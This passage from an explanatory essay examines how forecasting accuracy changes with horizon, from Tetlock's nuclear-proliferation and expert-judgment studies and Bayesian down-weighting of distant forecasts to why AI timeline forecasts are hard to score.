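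One specialist's notes from 1997 fit this picture. This person wrote that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and worried most about South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions. India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring, and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested the following year, and North Korea nine years later. Judging from the pattern of the forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think that this reasoning was common among the specialists and rare outside their circle. They also think that a few questions might reproduce most of it:

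- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it give up?

They suggest trying out such checklists on non-specialists in a repeat of the study covering 2024 to 2049.

If causal regularity is the right explanation, we could use it to predict where forecasters will have long-range skill. But Treisman's idea was applied to these results after they were known. For it to be useful in forecasting, someone would have to rate subjects by their regularity first and then check where specialists do well.

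Poast, of the University of Chicago, has a narrower explanation. Nuclear programmes are so technical that a newspaper reader will misjudge their progress and overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon, whereas border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand. This explains the non-specialists' false alarms but not their other mistake, giving India, Pakistan and North Korea probabilities about 20 points lower than the specialists did. People who thought bombs were easy to build should have given those three higher probabilities.

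Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that the non-specialists were relying on neorealism, a popular theory of international relations. According to neorealism, states can't count on anyone else to protect them, so threatened states that can build a bomb eventually will. Tetlock and colleagues checked this idea against eight countries that neorealists would have worried about but that never tested a nuclear weapon. The non-specialists gave higher probabilities than the specialists for all of them except Germany and Iran. But most of the gaps were only 4 to 8 points, and the non-specialists were also 4 points higher on the 12 candidates that the theory doesn't single out. A simpler reading is that the non-specialists knew less about each country, so their probabilities were too high for the unlikely cases and too low for the likely ones.

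Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major wars, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast considers the forecast "quite accurate". That is too generous, because the condition was never met and so nobody knows whether the forecast was right. A forecaster could accumulate any number of such successes by choosing unlikely conditions. As the researchers acknowledge in their reply, conditional forecasts are still more useful to a government that wants to know how sanctions would change the chance of an Iranian bomb.

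Treisman's own research suggests that forecasting can even get easier over longer periods. He found that countries with higher incomes are consistently more likely to become democracies over the next 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. He argues that development makes a country ready for democracy, and that a disruption, most often a change of leader, sets off the transition.

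Suppose, for example, that half of all autocracies are rich and half are poor, and that each has a 10% chance per year of losing its leader. When that happens, rich autocracies always become democracies and poor ones never do. A forecaster knows all this but can't predict when any leader will lose power. Over one year, the best forecasts of a change to democracy are 10% for rich autocracies and 0 for poor ones. Their skill score is only 0.05, because nearly all the uncertainty is about timing. Over 20 years, 88% of the rich autocracies will have become democracies, and forecasts based on the same knowledge have a skill score of 0.78. AUC also rises, from 0.76 to 0.95.

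But Treisman found his pattern in past data, which is much easier than stating it beforehand and attaching probabilities. Tetlock's forecasters had to commit themselves in advance, and their AUC was lower at 25 years than at 5 for both nuclear weapons and borders.

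## Should we assume that accuracy falls to chance?

Tetlock's 25-year forecasts cover two slow-moving subjects. On most other subjects, nobody has scored probability forecasts made that far ahead, so readers of a long-range forecast have to assume something about its accuracy. Many sceptics assume it is no better than chance.

The best-known statement of this view is in *Superforecasting*, where Tetlock and Gardner wrote that there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead, apart from the obvious (such as that there will be conflicts) and a few lucky hits. In the passage, which Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy quotes, they blamed the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems" and added that in Tetlock's earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

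That earlier research was his study of 284 political experts and their 82,361 forecasts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Big Think summarizes it as finding that the experts did little better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee". A Foreign Policy article that Tetlock co-wrote, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, says that most experts predicting events five years ahead do only marginally better than the chimps. The Washington Times (2012) went further, reporting a decline toward chance as chance itself when it put long-term expert predictions at about the accuracy of monkeys throwing darts.

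The argument behind the slogan has four steps:

1. In politics and economics, small causes can have large effects.
2. Nobody can observe all the small causes, so forecasting errors grow with the horizon.
3. Rare, extreme events that nobody foresees add to the errors.
4. Within five or ten years, the errors wipe out whatever the forecaster knew.

If all four are true, forecasts ten or more years ahead are no better than chance, except on obvious matters.

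Steps 1 to 3 are reasons to expect accuracy to fall, but only step 4 is about how fast it falls, and that is an empirical claim. Meteorologists learned by checking a great many forecasts that small errors in their data ruin a detailed forecast within weeks. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) describe how researchers turn a measure of forecast quality into a limit on how far ahead a forecast is acceptable. Weather forecasters have established ways of doing this, but ecologists rarely report such a limit, so people who use ecological forecasts don't know how far ahead to trust them. Nobody can tell just from knowing that an ecosystem is complicated whether forecasts about it stay useful for a week or a decade.

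### What the 2005 scores show

Most of the study's questions had three possible answers. For example, a country's GDP growth could accelerate, slow down or stay about the same. The short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead. The long-term ones usually looked three to five years ahead, because only a few 10-year forecasts and no 25-year forecasts had come due by 2005. A short-term question might be about which party would lead the legislature after the next election, and the long-term version about the next two elections. Because the two sets had such similar subjects, this is a fairer comparison of horizons than any of the studies of old technology forecasts.

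Muehlhauser checked the book's scores and found that the differences were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The table gives the scores and Tetlock's explanation of what they mean. Tetlock's discrimination score is the part of the Brier score that he and his colleagues call resolution.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
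|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

Forecasting at chance would give a discrimination score of 0. The experts lost about a fifth of their discrimination from the short horizon to the long one, and the non-experts lost less than a tenth. If the typical horizons were a year and a half and four years, even a straight line through the experts' two scores would reach 0 only around year 13. That date is as unreliable as any extension of the tournament curves, but the scores don't show experts reaching chance at year five.

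The slogan is closer to the truth when forecasters are compared with a rule that always gives the base rate. Subtracting the calibration error from the discrimination score shows how far they beat that rule. The experts scored 0.004 better than the rule in the short term and 0.005 worse in the long term, while the non-experts went from 0.001 worse to 0.001 better. Neither group had much short-term skill to lose by this measure. This fits Tetlock's later summary that the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy.

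Tetlock has since rejected the stronger versions of the claim. Tetlock and colleagues write that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the study never showed that experts did no better than chimps. Accuracy did fall as forecasts looked further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. They say the study "presented no data bearing directly on" whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years.

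### Unpredictable details, predictable averages

Some features of a system can be predicted even when small causes have large effects. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and keep repeating the step. An error in the starting value roughly doubles each time, so someone who knows that value to nine decimal places can't predict *x* beyond about 30 steps. They can still predict how often *x* will be below 0.25, because for almost any starting value the share is one third over a long run.

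A forecaster who gives a 33% chance that *x* will be below 0.25 at step 100 will be well calibrated over many starting values. Their Brier score will be 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Because of chaos, the forecaster can't tell which starting values will lead to an *x* below 0.25, but they can still use the base rate.

In the real world, some discrimination can also survive because not all cases follow the same rule. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how much the risk depends on the steepness of the slope, the soil type and the depth of the foundations. Engineers can therefore rank houses by risk without knowing what storms will come in the next 25 years.

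Averages are often easier to forecast than single years. Suppose a country's economy grows by 2% a year on average, with independent random swings of about 3 percentage points in either direction. Nobody can say whether there will be a recession 25 years from now, but average growth over the 25 years will be within 0.6 points of 2% about two-thirds of the time, because the swings partly cancel out. They don't cancel out completely, so uncertainty about the economy's size still grows over time. Total growth after 25 years will be about 50 points, give or take 15, compared with 2 points, give or take 3, after one year.

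Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether simple statistical models can forecast averages over decades. They used 136 series of annual data on growth, inflation, interest rates and similar variables, most running from the 1870s to 2020. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they had each model give a range meant to have a 68% chance of containing the average of the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and did it again.

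For variables such as growth and inflation, a model in which each year partly resembles the last did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years. Half of its success rates fell between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25. For interest rates, which drift, a model that predicts no change from the current level worked better. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

These are statistical forecasts, and a well-calibrated range can be too wide to be useful. Lunsford and West found that the best-calibrated models sometimes gave wider ranges than the others, though these models still scored well on a measure that penalises width. While the results don't show that a person could have predicted which countries would grow fastest, they show that errors at 25 years can be regular enough for a forecaster to estimate their rough size. The failure at 50 years is a reason not to assume that this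 regularity lasts.

### Rare events and unknown discoveries

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argues that rare, extreme events shape history more than anything forecasters can foresee. Tetlock and colleagues list him and the political economist Mark Blyth among those who have concluded that long-range forecasting is impossible. The Washington Times quotes the example that someone looking 20 years ahead in 1930 would have missed the rise of Hitler and the Second World War.

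That person would have forecast Europe's borders badly, but a forecast that far more American homes would have a radio by 1950 would have come true despite the war. Lunsford and West's data include the Depression and the war, and their first 25-year forecasts cover 1919 to 1943.

Extreme events are also less of a problem for probabilistic forecasts than for yes-or-no predictions. If a catastrophe happens in one 20-year period out of ten, 10% is the right forecast for each period, including the one in which it happens. But such events are too rare for anyone to know whether the right number is 10% or 2%.

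Taleb's point is stronger as a complaint about scoring. The Brier score gives every question the same weight. Suppose a forecaster answers 99 minor questions well and gives a 1% chance to a world war that then breaks out. The war worsens the average score by only about 0.01, though it matters more than the other 99 questions combined. So forecasters can do far better than chance on average and still be no help with the most important decisions. That is a good reason to ask what a score covers, but it doesn't show that accuracy falls to chance.

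In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper made the related argument that history depends on new knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* sympathizes with Popper's conclusions after seeing early results from a forecasting tournament, and suggests that long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. That may well be true, but a poll can still be informative if people's beliefs track reality. Forecasting a discovery also requires less knowledge than making it. Kahn and Wiener didn't know how to build the computers of 2000, but their forecasts about computing were mostly right.

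### Chance is not the worst case

Sceptics who assume that accuracy falls to chance may be too generous. Long-range forecasts can do worse than a simple baseline, for example because forecasters get the arithmetic wrong. Tetlock and colleagues describe how some people take a shortcut when estimating how risk builds up over time by adding the yearly risks, while others average them.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, and three forecasters all know this. Asked about the next year, they all say 5% and expect a Brier score of about 0.05. Asked about the next 20 years, they give different answers:

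| Method | Forecast for 20 years | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Compound the yearly risk correctly | 64% | 0.23 |
| Add the yearly risks | 100% | 0.36 |
| Average the yearly risks | 5% | 0.58 |

Both shortcuts do worse than always saying 50%. Nothing in the one-year scores would have revealed the difference between the three forecasters.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If forecasters know less about distant events but keep giving equally extreme probabilities, their scores will keep getting worse past the baseline. This may be why the experts' long-term forecasts in the 2005 study scored slightly worse than the base rate, although they retained most of their discrimination. The remedy is to make such forecasts less extreme rather than discard them, because they still contain information.

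### Giving distant forecasts less weight

The economist Duncan Webb has a model that does this systematically. David Bernard of Rethink Priorities applied it in 2023 to estimates of how much good a project will do. Bernard treats an estimate as a noisy signal that people should combine with their prior beliefs. A two-minute calculation and a careful experiment might give the same answer, but the experiment should change people's minds more.

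In Webb's model, the signal equals the true value plus random noise. The noise averages zero, and its variance grows with the horizon. The person's prior belief, meaning what they thought before seeing the signal, is centred on zero and has the same variance at every horizon. Both the noise and the prior follow a normal distribution. The best estimate is then the signal multiplied by a weight:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance at that horizon)

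Suppose, for illustration, that the prior variance is 1 and that the noise variance starts at 0.1 at year 1 and rises by 0.05 a year.

| Horizon | Noise variance | Weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 10 years | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 25 years | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| 50 years | 2.55 | 0.28 |
| 100 years | 5.05 | 0.17 |

If someone calculates that a project will produce 10 units of benefit in year 1 and another 10 in year 25, they should expect 9.1 and 4.3, because the remaining weight goes to a prior centred on zero. If the prior were centred on 6, the estimate for year 25 would be 7.7.

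The weight falls steadily but never reaches zero, because that would take infinite noise. Accuracy could fall to chance at year five only if the noise suddenly became infinite. Assuming instead that short-range accuracy carries over unchanged means assuming that the noise doesn't grow at all. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* lists something close to this second assumption among the available tools. It describes trusting people who are well calibrated in the short term to do well in the long term as probably unavoidable to some extent.

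### How fast does the noise grow?

Bernard estimated how noise grows using eight randomised trials in development economics, including trials of cash transfers in Colombia, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. Researchers had followed the participants for 5 to 20 years. The forecasts came from a statistical method that *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) had tested on nine such trials.

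The method first estimates how early outcomes predict late ones, using a separate set of people for whom both are known. It then uses that relationship to predict late outcomes for the trial's treated and control groups from their early results. The difference between the two predictions is the forecast of the long-run effect, which Bernard compared with the effect the trial eventually found.

He compared forecasts of the same outcome at different horizons. For instance, he could use either two or six years of data to forecast the effect of deworming on income after ten years. He measured effects in standard deviations of the control group's outcomes. The forecasts were too low by 0.047 on average, and he corrected for this before measuring the noise.

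The squared error grew by 0.0009 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031. When he dropped the restriction to the same outcome, the estimate was 0.0026, and its interval also included zero. The data are therefore compatible with no growth in noise over 20 years, but also with growth more than three times as fast as his best estimate of 0.0009.

For the prior variance, Bernard used 0.054, the variance of the true effects. He then extrapolated the noise far beyond the data, using a straight line and two curves. In his preferred estimate, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. (His introduction still gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, which don't match his final estimates.) The other cases give very different results. The middle column below applies the same formula at 25 years.

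| Assumed growth of the noise | Weight at 25 years | Years until the weight is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, best estimate, same outcome | 0.71 | 561 |
| Straight line, top of that interval | 0.41 | 158 |
| Straight line, best estimate, all outcomes pooled | 0.45 | 187 |
| Straight line, top of that interval | 0.27 | 84 |
| Accelerating, in proportion to years^1.5 | 0.33 | 68 |
| Slowing, in proportion to years^0.67 | 0.88 | 13,276 |

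Bernard chose the exponents in the last two rows for illustration, because he had too little data to estimate them. Part of the gap between 68 and 13,276 years arises because he made the curves agree at year 1, which leaves them far apart by year 20, where he has data. If they agreed at year 10 instead, the weight would still take about 150 years to reach 10% on one curve and 4,200 on the other. Even at 25 years, the weights in the table range from low enough to mostly ignore the forecast to high enough to mostly believe it.

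There is little basis for applying any of these numbers to judgmental forecasts. The trials measured outcomes such as income and health, and researchers may have chosen to follow up the trials with the most lasting effects, which would make the long run look more predictable than it is. Bernard could correct the forecasts' bias only because he knew the results, which someone reading a forecast for 2050 doesn't. The model also doesn't protect against forecasts that are all wrong in the same direction.

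The assumption that the prior variance stays constant matters just as much. If the range of plausible outcomes widens as fast as the noise, the weight doesn't fall. In the invented example, noise grows thirteenfold by year 25, and if the prior variance grew from 1 to 13, the weight would stay at 0.91. One reader of Bernard's post argued that the prior variance should instead shrink at very long horizons, since an action can plausibly make much more difference in ten years than in ten million. Distant forecasts would then deserve even less weight.

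### What to assume when there are no data

The model also applies roughly to probabilities, with the base rate as the prior. Dana, who forecast border changes in 100 countries, gave a probability of 60% for the riskier group and 20% for the rest, when the base rate was 10%. Giving her forecasts a weight of 0.2 changes the 60% to 20% and the 20% to 12%. The table shows the resulting Brier scores. The last column covers the case in which Dana knows nothing and borders change equally often in both of her groups.

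| Weight on Dana's forecasts | Brier score if she knows something | Brier score if she knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base rate only) | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.2 | 0.086 | 0.092 |
| 0.43 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.148 |

Giving Dana's forecasts full weight is a mistake in both cases. A small weight helps a little if she knows something and hurts even less if she doesn't. For a reader who thinks the two cases equally likely, the best weight is about 0.14. It would be zero only if the reader were certain that her forecasts contained no information, and nobody has the evidence to be certain, because no one has ever scored long-range forecasts on this type of question.

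The most defensible default is therefore to start from the base rate for the whole period and move part of the way towards the forecast, moving less as the horizon grows. How far to move is a judgment call. A larger move is justified if the forecaster has a good short-range record on similar questions, or if the forecast is about an average or a slow trend. Only a small move is justified if the forecast is very confident about a single event 20 years away. The gains in accuracy may be modest, as they are with Dana, and a reader who uses only the base rate won't do much worse.

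This advice is hardest to follow when there is no base rate, as with a technology that has never existed. Falling back on "chance" doesn't help. Giving a 50% probability that the technology will exist by 2035, by 2045 and by 2055 implies that it has no chance of arriving between 2035 and 2055, and giving 0% for each date is an extremely confident forecast. A sceptic who believes that nobody knows the date has to spread the probability over many decades, and choosing how to spread it is itself a long-range judgmental forecast.

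## How do AI timelines differ from tournament questions?

Besides lacking a base rate, AI timelines differ in other ways from the questions on which superforecasters earned their records. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* quotes one question from the geopolitical tournament: would the Turkish government release the imprisoned Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013? The question was about one person, one action and one date, and anyone could check the answer on the day. It was one of hundreds of questions, most of them on unrelated subjects.

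### One event instead of hundreds

Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035, another gives it 50%, and a reader trusts them equally. Even after waiting nine years for the outcome, the reader will have little evidence about which forecaster to believe. If the AI arrives by then, the odds will favour the second forecaster by only 2 to 1, because 50% is twice 25%. If it doesn't, they will favour the first by 1.5 to 1 (75% against 50%).

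Suppose the two disagree in the same way about 20 unrelated events, and ten of them happen. Each event that happens doubles the odds in favour of the second forecaster, and each one that doesn't cuts them by a third. The final odds are (2 × 2/3)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1. With 100 events, half of which happen, they are about 1.8 million to 1.

A real disagreement about AI gives similarly weak evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's forecast of when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, and Lifland gave about 50%. If this happens by then, the odds shift by less than 2 to 1 towards Kokotajlo, and if it doesn't, they shift by about 5 to 1 towards Lifland. But both forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.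 If governments slow it down, the outcome won't show who was right, just as nobody can score Mearsheimer's forecast about a Europe without NATO.

Asking about many AI milestones instead of one helps less than the number of questions suggests. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 questions provide about as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 2.

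AI questions are likely to be correlated because the same few trends drive most of the answers. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task (timed on human professionals) that the system completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive from a simple model that time horizon grows in proportion to the computing power used for training. They estimate that if computing power grows only as fast as OpenAI has projected, AI will handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. A forecaster who didn't foresee such a slowdown would probably be wrong about coding, mathematics and office work all at once.

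Surprises in the other direction can be correlated too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all occurred. These forecasts were probably closer to one mistake than to four. The results of METR's tests are also correlated, because its 228 tasks belong to only 79 families and an AI that succeeds at one task in a family tends to succeed at the others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, therefore follow METR in giving less weight to tasks from large families.

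### What would count as arrival?

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the clear-cut questions used in tournaments don't represent the messiness of the real world, and AI timelines are a good example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists definitions of AGI that range from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research or transforming the economy. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two similar-sounding questions. Asking about the same definition in different ways changed the answers by 10 to 15 years.

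The meaning of "human-level" also changes as machines improve. In 1964, beating the world chess champion might have seemed enough to qualify, but few people thought so after Deep Blue did it. Today's systems are much better in some fields than in others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

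Forecasting sites deal with this by writing concrete criteria. These make the question scorable, but usually also make the target narrower and easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think this biases the sites' dates towards the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute instead had its panel judge the outcomes, so its forecasters had to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology.

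### Base rates and feedback

Another tournament question, quoted in *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. A forecaster could start by counting how often presidents lose office within a few months. However, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe good comparison cases as elusive in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Their example is whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, for which the Cuban Missile Crisis is only a loose precedent.

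The lack of a base rate is therefore a difference of degree, but the lack of feedback makes it worse for AI. Tournament forecasters who relied on a bad comparison could find out within months and choose a better one next time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback on their predictions and what kind, and that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated. Someone who forecasts general intelligence for 2047 may have to wait until then for a result. Betting markets don't solve this, because bettors' money is locked up until the question resolves.

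### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI forecasts can affect what companies and governments do, whereas the tournament volunteers' forecasts about Kabila didn't affect whether he stayed in office. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers adopted it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon can likewise attract money and talent that make it arrive sooner.

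It can also lead people to slow AI down. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR's chart of time horizons helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Some forecasters intend this effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and argue for a pause.

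AI timeline forecasts are difficult to score because they can influence when AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of advanced AI by 2030, governments respond by slowing development, and the AI arrives in 2036. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown. If the forecast had instead attracted investment that sped up development, it might have received a better score than it deserved.

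### A trend and a threshold

Many AI timelines combine a trend with a threshold. The forecaster measures how fast AI or one of its inputs is growing, decides what level would be enough, and works out when the trend will reach that level.

Suppose advanced AI needs a million times as much computing power as today's best system, a gap of 6 powers of ten. If computing power grows by 0.5 powers of ten a year (roughly tripling), the wait is 6 / 0.5 = 12 years. The table shows how the wait changes if either number is wrong.

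| Gap (powers of ten) | Growth of 0.6 a year | Growth of 0.5 a year | Growth of 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 6 | 10 years | 12 years | 15 years |
| 8 | 13 years | 16 years | 20 years |

Uncertainty about the growth rate alone gives a range of 10 to 15 years, and uncertainty about the gap alone gives 8 to 16 years. Together they give a range of about 7 to 20 years. If the two errors are unrelated, uncertainty about the gap accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the estimate.

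Waiting lets forecasters learn much more about the growth rate than about the threshold. Suppose that after five years everyone knows the growth rate is exactly 0.5 powers of ten a year. The trend has covered 2.5 powers of ten, but nobody knows whether 1.5 or 5.5 remain, so the AI could still be anywhere from 3 to 11 years away. That 8-year range is as wide as it was at the start. Unless someone finds a better way to estimate the threshold, the range won't narrow until year 8 passes without the AI arriving, which would rule out the smallest gap.

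Tournament accuracy curves don't measure errors in choosing a threshold. A tournament question about the Nikkei 225, for example, stated the threshold, so forecasters only had to judge where the index would go. Someone forecasting AI timelines also has to judge which level of AI capability matters.

Forecasters disagree widely about the threshold. Some models assume that AI will need about as much computing power as the human brain, but estimates of that amount differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues say that modest changes in such numbers can move the forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, used METR's time horizons for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) points out that one forecaster put the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks of 1.5 months and another at tasks of 10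 years. At the model's starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that difference alone shifts the forecast by 28 months.

titotal, a computational physicist, objected more strongly to the shape of the curve. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value and whatever the threshold. titotal accepts that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it over the countless other curves that grow faster than an exponential.

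The task-length scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range could therefore make a forecaster too optimistic about the next one.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to avoid the threshold problem by changing what it measured. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they didn't know what time horizon matched their coding milestone, or whether any finite one did. They now preferred "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In Kokotajlo's simplest version, uplift starts at 2, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and the milestone comes when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,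 or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold matters much less with this measure. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The starting value is now the weak point. Kokotajlo thought uplift might be as low as 1.04, and starting there would delay the milestone until spring 2030.

The group also calculated dates from time horizons and from company revenue. All three methods gave similar answers, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All three methods were ways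 of setting the same number in one model, so they could agree even if another part of the model was wrong.

### What makes AI easier to forecast

AI forecasters have several steadily growing quantities to work from, whereas forecasters in 2011 had none for predicting how long Bashar al-Assad would remain in power. The computing power used to train the most advanced AI systems has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010 (0.6 to 0.8 powers of ten). More computing power has also improved AI models in a fairly regular way, and this kind of causal regularity may have helped Tetlock's nuclear specialists.

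Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends as a highly robust signal and specific dates for general intelligence as a weak one. These ratings are judgments about how consistent the evidence is, not measurements of forecasting accuracy. Language models also drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it. But the ratings fit the arithmetic above, where a forecaster can know the trend well and still be wrong about the date by years. Whitfill and colleagues warn that steady growth may also stop.

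The other advantage is that a timeline is easy to revise, so someone planning for 2050 doesn't have to keep relying on a forecast from 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But later revisions don't help people who have to decide now, and changes of that size show that the earlier dates deserved little weight.

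### Do tournament habits still help?

The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to compare several reference classes (groups of similar past cases) and to extrapolate quantities that change continuously. Mellers and colleagues report that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year. For AI, though, the choice of reference class can determine the forecast.

Laplace's rule for events that have never happened puts the chance of a first success next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years of failure. Counting from 1956, when AI researchers held their founding workshop, gives 70 years of failure and a 22% chance of success in the next 20 years. Counting from 2012, when the methods behind today's systems began to spread rapidly, gives 14 years of failure and a 57% chance. Both calculations start from a base rate, but the rule doesn't specify which year to count from.

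The meaning of "normal" is also unclear when a quantity keeps growing. A forecaster could start by assuming either that little will change or that the trend will continue. The superforecasters' low probabilities in 2022 seem to reflect the first assumption, though the superforecasters may have just known less about AI than the experts, who gave the same four results an average probability of 24.6%.

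By 2026 the superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The best system at the time managed about an hour and a half. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, as METR's main measure did on average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach eight hours around autumn 2027. So starting from a base rate doesn't have to make people slow to expect change. It seems most useful for AI when the forecaster treats the trend as the base rate, but it still doesn't help with the threshold.

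The tournament team improved its averaged forecasts by pushing them away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%, but the same adjustment would probably harm AI forecasts. It worked in the tournament because the volunteers knew different things. Mellers and colleagues found no reason to use it for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared their information. AI forecasters mostly study the same few charts, so pushing their average towards certainty would mainly add overconfidence.

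Frequent small updates are harder to judge. They suit news that arrives in small pieces, but a single strong piece of evidence can justify a large change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is about to accelerate. A report then appears that had a 40% chance of appearing if progress was accelerating and only a 4% chance if it wasn't. The forecaster should move from 20% to 71%. Moving only to 25%, out of a general preference for small steps, would ignore most of the evidence.

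The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the jumps in November 2026 were late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that AI companies had already been describing how fast they were moving, and that people should have made much of the change months earlier. If so, the tournament habit would have helped them. He also worries that some people are now overreacting.

Kokotajlo's recent forecasts show why that worry is reasonable. According to Sarma and colleagues, his date for general intelligence moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for the coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. The milestones aren't identical, but someone who had stayed at 2027 throughout would have ended up with nearly the same date. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes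 similar moves by other forecasters, with dates getting earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A forecast for 2050 shouldn't shift by years every time the news changes direction, even if each move was reasonable given the news at the time.

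## How have AI forecasts made years ahead turned out?

People have been predicting human-level AI for decades, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 of these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years from when the prediction was made. Experts contradicted each other considerably, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

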